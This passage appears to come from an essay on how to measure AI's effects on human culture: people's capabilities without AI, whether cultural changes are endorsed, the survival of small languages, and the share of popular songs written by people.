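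Applying a capability standard would mean checking whether people could still do what they value if they stopped using AI or if its price rose. A student who lets AI write her essays has lost little if she can still write when she wants to. If a generation never learns to write or to settle a quarrel without AI, its members depend on whoever controls it.

To judge whether a cultural change is endorsed, researchers need evidence from before people's values change. They could ask people now which changes they would regret, then compare the answers with what happens over the next twenty years. If people come to accept something they once dreaded, they may have learned better or AI may have shaped their judgment. To help tell which, researchers could also hear from people who had used AI very little and from heavy users who had stopped.

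When the standard is survival, the relevant evidence depends on what is supposed to survive. A small language would be harmed if children stopped speaking it because the AI systems they talked to used only English. Sahoo warns that these systems already represent Indigenous languages poorly. The clearest sign of harm to a community would be that it broke up, or that its members began to die, after adopting a belief that AI had spread.

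Human influence is fairly easy to track with figures such as the share of popular songs that people write. Anyone who values that influence in itself would already consider a large fall in the share harmful, while those who value it as a safeguard would care more about whether people can still get rid of something they dislike. People largely could with the Sydney persona, since AI companies now usually adjust the models they sell to keep it from emerging.
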